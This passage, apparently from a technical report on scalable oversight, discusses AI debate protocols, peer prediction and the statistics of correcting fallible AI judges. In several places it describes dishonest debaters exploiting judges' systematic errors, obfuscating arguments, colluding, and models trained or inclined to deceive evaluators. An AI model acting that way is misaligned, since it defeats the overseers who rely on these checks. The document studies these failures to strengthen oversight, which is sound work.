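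Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much the judge has to read. They define *Debate Query Complexity* as the smallest number of bits, or binary digits, that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. To keep this number low, they use cross-examination, a technique that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues discussed in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If there are *s* steps, the judge reads log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) bits to learn which step Bob means, one bit for its result and two for its inputs:

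bits read ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3

The judge reads 13 bits for a computation with 1,024 steps and 23 bits for one with a million. It cannot do much better, because it must read at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits when the answer depends on all *n* input bits. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most three.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the checker must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, they put the number at about 20. That is close to the minimum, and longer computations need more. If the number of steps is the cube of the input size, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

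However, the formula counts bits, not the time needed to judge them. The last step in a computation is trivial to check, but a debate about the review might end with the question "Was this trial well conducted?", which could take an expert a day to answer. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited power or when the judge has to make value judgements.

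### Obfuscated arguments

In the dispute over the number of falls, Bob could find the error by adding up the records himself. But Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that an honest debater may know a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. She and others called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She argues that no whole number from 2 up to the square root divides it, then splits that range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. Bob knows she is wrong because a fast test shows that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal the divisors, so he doesn't know which half to dispute. Alice splits each disputed range in half again, so Bob would have to guess correctly about 1,000 times in a row to reach the divisor.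 If he guesses wrong once, the debate ends at a number that does not divide the original, and the judge rules for Alice, who doesn't need to know the divisors either.

Bob could win this debate by showing the judge the fast test, but other false claims may have no such shortcut. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that, in general, the opponent of an obfuscated argument can only guess where the false part is. Letting Bob win by declaring an argument obfuscated would not help, because he could say the same of a sound argument that he cannot refute.

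The review could easily contain such an argument. Alice might support the recommendation with hundreds of plausible judgements about individual trials, a few of which are wrong. Bob may have good general reasons to doubt the conclusion but be unable to tell which judgements are wrong.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

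If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she cannot reliably improve on Bob's estimates. Suppose her claim depends on 100 parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a probability of 99%, and Alice has no reason to raise or lower any of them. The method fails here because if every part were true, the right probabilities would be 100%, barely different from 99%, yet her claim would be true instead of false. The proof therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences.

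Li and colleagues found a simpler way to use the same condition. Alice again breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either dispute one part or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

For example, suppose both debaters accept that the classes are safe if most of the 99 published studies are sound and support that conclusion. Alice says that 66 do. If the classes do not meet this standard, at most 49 studies really support them, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false statement. If Alice had said that only 50 studies support her, one false statement would overturn the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, he could object to that argument without checking any of the studies.

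Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 when two-thirds of the parts support a majority vote. Bob's chance of choosing a false part is at least 1/ρ. If each part has to be broken down again, the chance of following false statements through all *d* levels is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so one debate would usually miss the problem, but 300 debates would find it more than 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean reading 99 × 99 × 99 statements, or almost a million.

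The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on every question, whereas under the earlier proof, the dishonest side could still win on a small fraction of questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make it harder to train an AI to find that strategy.

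Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and would collapse if one of them were wrong. That seems right for a claim about the general direction of the evidence, but it is a serious restriction for a claim such as "No trial has reported an injury". An argument that goes through the trials one by one is the most sensitive kind, because a single exception defeats it, so Alice could lose even if the claim were true. Ordinary debate doesn't have this restriction, but it depends on Bob being able to find the exception.

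Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, putting questions to people without any assumption about how their answers fit together. The number of judgements such a protocol needs must grow at least in proportion to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Theorists who want debate to handle more sensitive arguments will therefore have to assume something about how people judge.

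Breaking work into parts may also fail to make it easier to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming. A comparable question in the falls review is whether a trial in nursing homes is relevant to people who live at home. Experts may disagree about this as much as about the recommendation. Breaking work up still helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do in work of this kind.

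### When the judge is wrong

The theorems allow a judge to make random mistakes, which debaters can overcome by asking the same question several times. Systematic mistakes are harder to overcome. Suppose a judge answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly but always trusts trials run by famous hospitals. If Alice can arrange her argument so that every dispute ends with such a trial, the judge may be wrong in every debate.

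*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) argues that judges' systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, a problem it calls judge hacking, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. This account of the paper comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). A jury's diversity matters more than its size, because a majority vote corrects errors only when the judges make different ones. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. Average error rates can also be misleading, because what matters is how often the judges are wrong on the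 questions that a dishonest debater can steer them towards.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed building the judge's mistakes into the rules of debate. The protocol assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions up to that limit. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors within the limit.

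It is hard to decide which questions the fraction should refer to. Suppose ε is 1%, and the authority measures it against a million questions people ordinarily ask about medical studies. Bob can then replace 10,000 answers, which is more than enough to cover all 300 claims in the review, so Alice could never win. If the authority instead counts only the questions that the review's debates put to the judge, Bob can replace about three answers in 300. But the debaters choose these questions, and the judge may be wrong about far more than 1% of them.

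In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no ground truth. Irving replied that larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes produce more accurate answers to compare with the judge's. This again relies on a better expert, whom someone would have to test. Irving also suggested raising ε until debate stops being useful and then reducing it a little, though he acknowledged that this is not ideal. This method would set the margin for error near the largest value that leaves debate useful, whether or not that margin is enough to make the verdicts safe.

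Debate also depends on the two sides remaining opponents. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that if one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss, the debaters have an incentive to cooperate, even if this makes the result less accurate. Even when they compete, the losing side may deliberately complicate the argument, hoping that a confused judge will mistakenly rule in its favor.

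The theorems describe perfect play, so they cannot show how well real models debate. The evidence on that is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes gains from training models with debate.

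### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction rewards people for honest reports even though nobody can check them against the truth. It does not need anyone to find an error or settle an argument. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for uses such as product reviews.

Suppose the authority asks two reviewers to read the same set of trials and label each one "good" or "bad". The simplest scheme pays them whenever they agree. Assume that half the trials are good, that each reviewer recognises the right label 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

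0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

But if they both say "good" every time, they agree on every trial. They earn more and don't have to read anything.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh fixed this in 2013 by subtracting how often the reviewers would agree on different items. The authority compares the first reviewer's label for one trial with the second reviewer's label for another. Honest reviewers each say "good" half the time, so these labels match with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Their score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Reviewers who always say "good" agree just as often on different trials as on the same one, so they score zero.

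| How the reviewers choose their labels | Agreement on the same trial | Agreement on different trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other reverses every label | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every label | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
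| Both say "good" if the paper is longer than average | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second, third and fourth rows show why the repair works. Neither reviewer can gain by cheating alone, and if both always give the same label, they earn nothing. In the fifth row, reviewers who reverse every label earn the same scores as honest ones, though the authority could easily notice this by checking a few obvious cases.

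The last row is more troubling. Its reviewers label each trial by whether the paper is longer than average, which has nothing to do with whether the trial is good. If half the papers are longer than average, these reviewers earn almost three times as much as honest ones, because they agree perfectly and their labels still vary from trial to trial. The usual proofs rule this out by assuming that reviewers can coordinate only on their honest opinions of each item. But real reviewers can also see the paper's length, the journal's name and the researchers' reputations.

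The score also becomes less informative when nearly all items are good. If 270 of the review's 300 claims are right, reviewers with the same 80% accuracy say "good" 74% of the time. Two unrelated labels match about 62% of the time, so the reward for honesty shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.06.

### Peer prediction with language models

Labels such as "good" are easy to compare, but two long reports never match word for word. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers by using a language model to measure how much one answer helps to predict another. They call this model the *expert*, although it can be much weaker than the models it scores. If *A* is the answer being scored and *B* is another participant's answer to the same question, the score is

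log Pr(*B* | *A*) − log Pr(*B*)

where Pr(*B*) is the probability that the expert gives to *B* before seeing *A*, and Pr(*B* | *A*) is the probability afterwards. For example, if reading *A* raises the probability from 25% to 50%, *A* earns one point with logarithms to base 2. If it lowers the probability to 12.5%, *A* loses one point. The second term does the same job as the subtraction in the reviewers' scores: an answer that merely repeats what the expert would have predicted anyway earns nothing.

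The method comes with two theorems. If the participants and experts start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely, then no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other stable pattern of behaviour rewards anyone more than when everyone is honest. If their starting beliefs differ, roughly the same result holds given enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same varied population.

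Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The questions had known answers, but the scoring did not use them. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to choose better and worse answers for further training. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a model judge to choose the answers worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

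Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of a model judge, the judge's scores predicted honesty worse than random guessing did. Peer prediction worked well even when the model was more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as this gap grew. The researchers' explanation is that a weak expert has to rely on the other participants' answers, while a strong one can work out the answer by itself. A misleading answer therefore does more damage to a weak expert's predictions and gets a lower score. They saw the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback, without being instructed to deceive.

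These results are less reassuring for individual answers. The honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant, where chance would give 50%. In a separate test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters but −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the larger expert. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a simple right-or-wrong outcome are bound to be low, but that does not explain a negative one. They recommend choosing the expert by trying several models on tasks with known answers, which partly brings back the need for known answers that peer prediction was meant to avoid.

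The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject. When the researchers averaged the scores within each subject, it was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that participants in technical subjects start with more similar beliefs, as the theorems require. If so, the method should work better for judging the review's statistics than its recommendation. The participants were models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

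The theorems cover only a participant who lies alone, so they do not rule out collusion. The researchers tested groups of four with one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. A much smaller expert was more resistant to larger groups of deceivers, though its results were inconsistent with three.

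Models can share an error without colluding, because many learn from similar text and developers often train one model on another's answers. If the models that assess the falls review have all learned to trust small trials too much, each assessment will help the expert predict the others, and a model that correctly doubted those trials might receive the lowest score.

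## The statistics of sampling and of correcting a fallible judge

After a program has matched the quotations, the falls review still needs about five hours of reading, and the health authority may not have that much time for every review it commissions. It could have a person read only some of the claims, or it could have a model judge read all of them and have experts check a few of its verdicts. Statistics can show how much either approach proves.

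### What a clean sample proves

Suppose 6 of the review's 300 claims are wrong, and a reader checks 60 claims picked at random. One wrong claim escapes the sample with probability 240/300. If it does, the next escapes with probability 239/299, and so on. The chance that all six escape is

(240/300) × (239/299) × (238/298) × (237/297) × (236/296) × (235/295) ≈ 0.26

The reader therefore has about a 74% chance of meeting at least one wrong claim, and would have to read 117 claims to raise that chance to 95%. If only one claim is wrong, a sample of 60 has a 20% chance of including it, and the reader would have to read 285 of the 300 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

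In practice nobody knows how many claims are wrong, so the error rate has to be inferred from the sample. If a share *p* of a very large body of work is wrong, then *n* random items contain no errors with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a reader finds no errors in 300 random items, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

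The 95% confidence level describes how the method performs. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would come out clean at most about 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the authority had reason to expect beforehand.

The rule is slightly too cautious when the sample is a large part of the whole. For a clean sample of 60, it gives a limit of 5%, or 15 of the review's 300 claims, but the exact calculation rules out 14 or more.

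Both calculations assume that the reader recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the reader notices only 80% of them, the chance of catching at least one of the six falls from 74% to about 65%, and the rule of three becomes 3/(0.8*n). The authority must also pick the claims after the review arrives, because a producer who knew the sample in advance could take care over those claims alone. Freivalds' checker keeps its random column secret for the same reason. A clean sample from one review doesn't guarantee anything about the next, which nobody has sampled.

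### Deciding whether to accept a batch

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out rules for accepting or rejecting batches of telephone equipment without testing every piece, a method called *acceptance sampling*. Under such a rule, an inspector tests *n* items and accepts the batch if no more than *c* are defective.

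The choice of *c* balances the risk of rejecting a good batch against the risk of accepting a bad one. The chances of acceptance below assume a sample of 60 of the review's 300 claims and a reader who recognises every error.

| Rule | 3 wrong claims in the review | 6 wrong claims | 15 wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the sample contains no errors | 51% | 26% | 3% |
| Accept if it contains at most one error | 90% | 66% | 16% |

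The strict rule rejects nearly all reviews with 15 wrong claims, but also half of those with only three. The lenient rule rejects far fewer good reviews but accepts one in six of the bad ones. Only a larger sample can reduce both kinds of error at once.

The authority also has to decide what to do with a review that fails. Correcting the error in the sample and then accepting the review would likely leave about four other errors, because one error in 60 claims suggests about five in 300. In many of Dodge and Romig's plans, inspectors went on to test every item in a rejected batch.

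### Sampling by importance

Random sampling works well for estimating an error rate but is unlikely to catch a single disastrous error. Financial auditors care about both, since one false invoice for a million dollars can matter more than a hundred small mistakes. One of their solutions, *monetary-unit sampling*, treats each dollar in the accounts as an item to sample.

Suppose a company's ledger lists invoices worth $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate up to $500,000 of false entries. A sample of 60 dollars with no false entries is enough by the rule of three, because 3/60 of $10 million is $500,000. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 166,667th dollar from there, and checks the whole invoice that contains each selected dollar. An invoice for $200,000 is certain to be selected, while one for $2,000 has about a 1% chance.

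A literature review's recommendation depends on some claims far more than on others. Suppose a review makes 300 claims and its recommendation rests directly on 30 of them. A reader with time to check 60 could check all 30 and a random 30 of the other 270. The reader would then be certain to check any wrong claim among the crucial 30, instead of having the 20% chance that a random sample of 60 from all 300 would give. The drawback is that if the review has six wrong claims and all are minor, the chance of checking at least one of them falls from 74% to 51%.

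Unequal sampling also makes the raw error count misleading. If the reader finds three errors among the 30 crucial claims and one among the 30 minor ones, that is four errors in 60, or 6.7%. But each minor claim in the sample stands for nine in the review, so the estimate is 3 + 9 = 12 errors in 300, or 4%. This correction works only if the reader knows each claim's chance of selection. A reader who follows up whatever looks suspicious may find more errors per hour, but can't turn the result into an error rate and will miss errors that don't look suspicious, which is a good reason to keep part of any sample random.

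Sampling the review's claims can't reveal the four trials it left out, since those claims don't mention them. Auditors look for missing ledger entries by starting from the documents and checking that each is recorded in the ledger, the reverse of how they look for false entries. The authority could likewise draw trials from a public registry and check whether the review covers each one. If the registry lists 100 relevant trials and the review omits four, a sample of 40 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. This method can't find unregistered trials.

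### Correcting a judge with known error rates

A model judge can read every claim, but it makes mistakes, so the share of claims it accepts can differ from the share that are correct. Medical screening has a similar problem because tests misdiagnose some people, and in 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the same correction to model judges.

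Suppose the authority has commissioned 40 reviews with 12,000 claims in all, and a model judge decides whether the cited passage supports each claim. Let *θ* be the true share of supported claims, *q*<sub>1</sub> the judge's sensitivity and *q*<sub>0</sub> its specificity. The judge accepts a share *q*<sub>1</sub> of the supported claims and mistakenly accepts a share 1 − *q*<sub>0</sub> of the others. The total share it accepts is therefore

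*p* = *θq*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*θ* = (*p* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 60% of the claims, the true share of supported claims is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. With 12,000 claims, half of them supported, the judge would accept 5,400 of the supported claims and 1,800 of the unsupported ones, for a total of 7,200, or 60%.

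This judge would report 30% if no claim had support and 90% if every claim did. It overrates any system whose true score is below 75% and underrates any system above that. It would also show a real improvement of ten points as only six.

### How the interval depends on expert labels

The authority won't know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it has to estimate them from claims that experts have also labelled. Let *m*<sub>1</sub> be the number of these that the experts call supported, *m*<sub>0</sub> the number they call unsupported, and *n* the number of claims the judge has scored. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

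[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *θ*<sup>2</sup>*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *θ*)<sup>2</sup>*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> ] / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>

Running the judge on more claims shrinks only the first term. Suppose experts label 200 random claims and find 100 supported and 100 unsupported, and the judge had accepted 90 of the supported claims and 30 of the unsupported ones. The 95% interval is then 50% plus or minus 9.1 percentage points. If the judge scored a million claims instead of 12,000, the margin would still be 8.9 points, whereas four times as many expert labels would cut it roughly in half. If the judge is little better than chance, the divisor is close to zero and the interval is very wide.

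Without the correction, the authority would report 60% plus or minus 0.9 points, a narrow interval far from the true value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with the same error rates, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value except at a few scores, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The authority could have ignored the judge and averaged the 200 expert labels. That would have given 50% plus or minus 6.9 points, which is more precise than the corrected judge's estimate. The Rogan–Gladen method uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy and ignores what they show directly about the claims. A formula from Lee and colleagues implies that, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can be more precise than the expert labels alone, even with unlimited judging. At 90%, the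 corrected judge is more precise only if the true score is between about 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues measured seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

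### Reusing a correction for another system

The Rogan–Gladen method can be used even when the labelled claims contain a different proportion of errors from the claims under test. The authority could measure the judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims, then apply the result to reviews in which 90% of the claims are correct. But the judge's error rates on each kind of claim must be the same in the labelled set as in the reviews.

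Reusing a judge's measured error rates often fails when different systems produce the work. Suppose systems A and B both get half of their claims right, but B writes more persuasively. The judge accepts 90% of the correct claims from each, but it accepts 40% of B's wrong claims and only 30% of A's, so it scores A at 60% and B at 65%. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on A lowers A to 50% and B to 58%, which widens B's false lead from five points to eight.

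*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the damage is inversely proportional to *J*, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus one. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In tests on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on answers from one model and 0.38 on answers from another. One comparison with a shared correction confidently put the wrong model ahead. On mathematics questions, the judges treated the two models more alike, and the corrected estimates did relatively well. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system before comparing them, though this uses some of the expert labels that sharing a correction was meant to save.

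### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Let *f* be the judge's verdict on an item and *Y* the expert's, each 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported". The estimate is

(average of *f* over all *N* judged items) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* expert-labelled items)

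The judge supplies a first answer, and the experts measure by how much it is too high or too low. In the example, the judge accepts 60% of the 12,000 claims. Among the 200 with expert labels it accepts 120 while the experts accept 100, so it overrates by ten points and the estimate is 50%. The 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √( variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N* )

When *N* is large, the second term almost vanishes, and the width depends on how much the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' scores varies from item to item. If the judge scored every item too high by the same amount, the subtraction would remove the error completely.

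The method needs expert labels from a random sample of the same kind of work, and it can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. If 90% of claims are right and the judge has the same error rates as before, the differences *f* − *Y* vary more than the labels *Y*. With 200 labels, the margin of error would be 4.7 points, compared with 4.2 for the expert labels alone.

A refinement known as PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

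(average of *Y* over labelled items) + *λ* × (average of *f* over all items − average of *f* over labelled items)

A weight of 0 leaves the judge out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives almost the original formula. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone, although estimating that weight from a few labels adds some error. The methods compare as follows for the 12,000 claims, with 200 expert labels.

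| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | 0.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | 9.1 |
| Experts alone | 50% | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 6.1 |
| The same with the best weight | 50% | 5.5 |

### How many expert labels a judge can save

With the best weight and many judged items, the judge reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction *ρ*<sup>2</sup>, the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for planning studies. In the example, *ρ*<sup>2</sup> is 0.375, so 125 labels with the judge give the same precision as 200 labels without it.

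Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a planning formula. If a study would need *n*\* expert labels without a judge, and the judge scores *N* items, a rearrangement of the formula gives the number of labels needed:

*n* = *N* / [ 1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>) ]

For *n*\* = 200 and *ρ*<sup>2</sup> = 0.7, scoring 2,000 items with the judge reduces the number of labels needed to 65. Scoring more items has diminishing returns, and the number of labels never falls below *n*\*(1 − *ρ*<sup>2</sup>), which is 60 here. The planner has to estimate *ρ*<sup>2</sup> from a pilot study, and an estimate that is too high leads to too few labels. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

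Real values of *ρ*<sup>2</sup> vary widely. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model judges on occupational tasks, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. Even a perfectly tuned correction could narrow the margin by only about 4%, and in practice using the judges' scores did not consistently improve on human labels alone.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, had better results with machine translation, a field with many automatic scoring methods. On six datasets from an annual translation competition, combining automatic and human scores consistently gave narrower confidence intervals than human scores alone, and the intervals still contained the true difference between systems about 95% of the time. When the researchers used only GEMBA, a scoring method based on a language model, the intervals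 were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time, though they were meant to do so 95% of the time. They also found that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when there are few human labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

Let *b* be the share of items the evaluated model gets right and *AG* the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if *AG* is at least one half but no greater than *b*, then *ρ*<sup>2</sup> is at most one half. A judge that is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its task, which is the case that matters most for new AI systems, can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many items it scores. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same random samples of right-or-wrong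 verdicts can do better than the weighted formula above.

The falls review, for example, has 30 wrong claims in 300, so a judge that is exactly as accurate as the review also makes 30 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 30 wrong claims and makes all its mistakes by rejecting 30 correct ones. Everything it accepts is then correct, but only half of the 60 claims it rejects are wrong, and its verdict doesn't help identify which.

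| The judge's 30 mistakes | Agreement with the truth | *ρ*<sup>2</sup> | Labels needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects 30 right claims | 90% | 0.44 | 56 |
| It rejects 15 right claims and accepts 15 wrong ones | 90% | 0.20 | 80 |
| It accepts all 30 wrong claims | 90% | 0 | 100 |

The judge in the last row accepts everything. Its agreement rate is as high as the others', but it saves no labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no agreement rate below 100% guarantees any saving.

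The factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model it assesses, the limit rises to a factor of eight. A judge that can read the cited paper might be that accurate on claims such as "The trial enrolled 412 people". It seems much less likely to be that accurate on "The trial was well conducted", because judging that claim takes the same expertise as making it.

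Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. On MMLU, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model under test. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving approached two in some cases but never reached it. Having the judge report probabilities instead of plain verdicts increased the saving, which slightly exceeded a factor of two for one judge assessing a model 5% less accurate than itself. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it assesses, so newer judges will face the same limit when they assess models as good as themselves.

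### Why high agreement does not secure a correct ranking

People often use a judge to rank systems, but Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge with a high agreement rate can put them in exactly the wrong order.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 95. Both are right on the 80 questions that the judge gets right, so they agree with it there. On the other 20, a model agrees with the judge only when the model is also wrong, which happens ten times for A and five times for B. The judge therefore gives A 90 points and B 85, and B would lose another point for each additional question it got right.

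Real models don't follow this pattern perfectly, but the problem appears in practice. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade the benchmark's ten leading models, and the resulting ranking was badly wrong.

They also work out how much agreement would be enough. If a judge agrees with the truth on a share *r* of items, its score for a system can be off by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. Two systems can have errors in opposite directions, so their order is certain only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is ten points at 95% agreement. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, and guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would require a rate above 99% for every model. This is a worst case. A judge that overrates all systems equally would still rank them correctly, but we can't tell from an agreement rate whether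 a judge does this.

### Choosing which items experts should read

Judge scores can also help choose which items experts label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares this with using the scores to correct the estimate afterwards. Its simplest method sorts all items into ten groups by judge score, sends experts the same fraction of each group, and averages the expert labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores never enter the final estimate, so a bad judge cannot bias it.

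They tested the method on human preferences between chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems, where people had marked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. Across eight comparisons of preference data, random sampling without groups produced 7% to 62% more squared error than sampling with them. For most of the question-answering systems, it produced around twice as much error or more. After grouping, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the grouping already used most of the information in the scores.

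Kim calculates that asking experts to label fewer items where the judge predicts their labels well can save up to about 13% of labels. But relying on the judge's own confidence to find those items is risky. When Liu and colleagues used it to allocate labels, the squared error fell by half for one system and rose by 72% for another. In the system that did worst, the judge was almost certain about the group with the highest scores, so the method cut that group's allocation from 25 labels to five, even though people had found the evidence adequate for only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests.

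The authority's cautious choice is to group claims by judge score and sample every group at the same rate. It can still read all the crucial claims separately. If it wants to compare systems, it should test the ranking directly, because Liu and colleagues found that more accurate scores for individual systems did not always make it easier to pick the best one.

### Certifying that errors are rare

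Sometimes the authority needs to answer only a yes-or-no question, such as whether fewer than 10% of claims are wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that accounts for the judge's mistakes.

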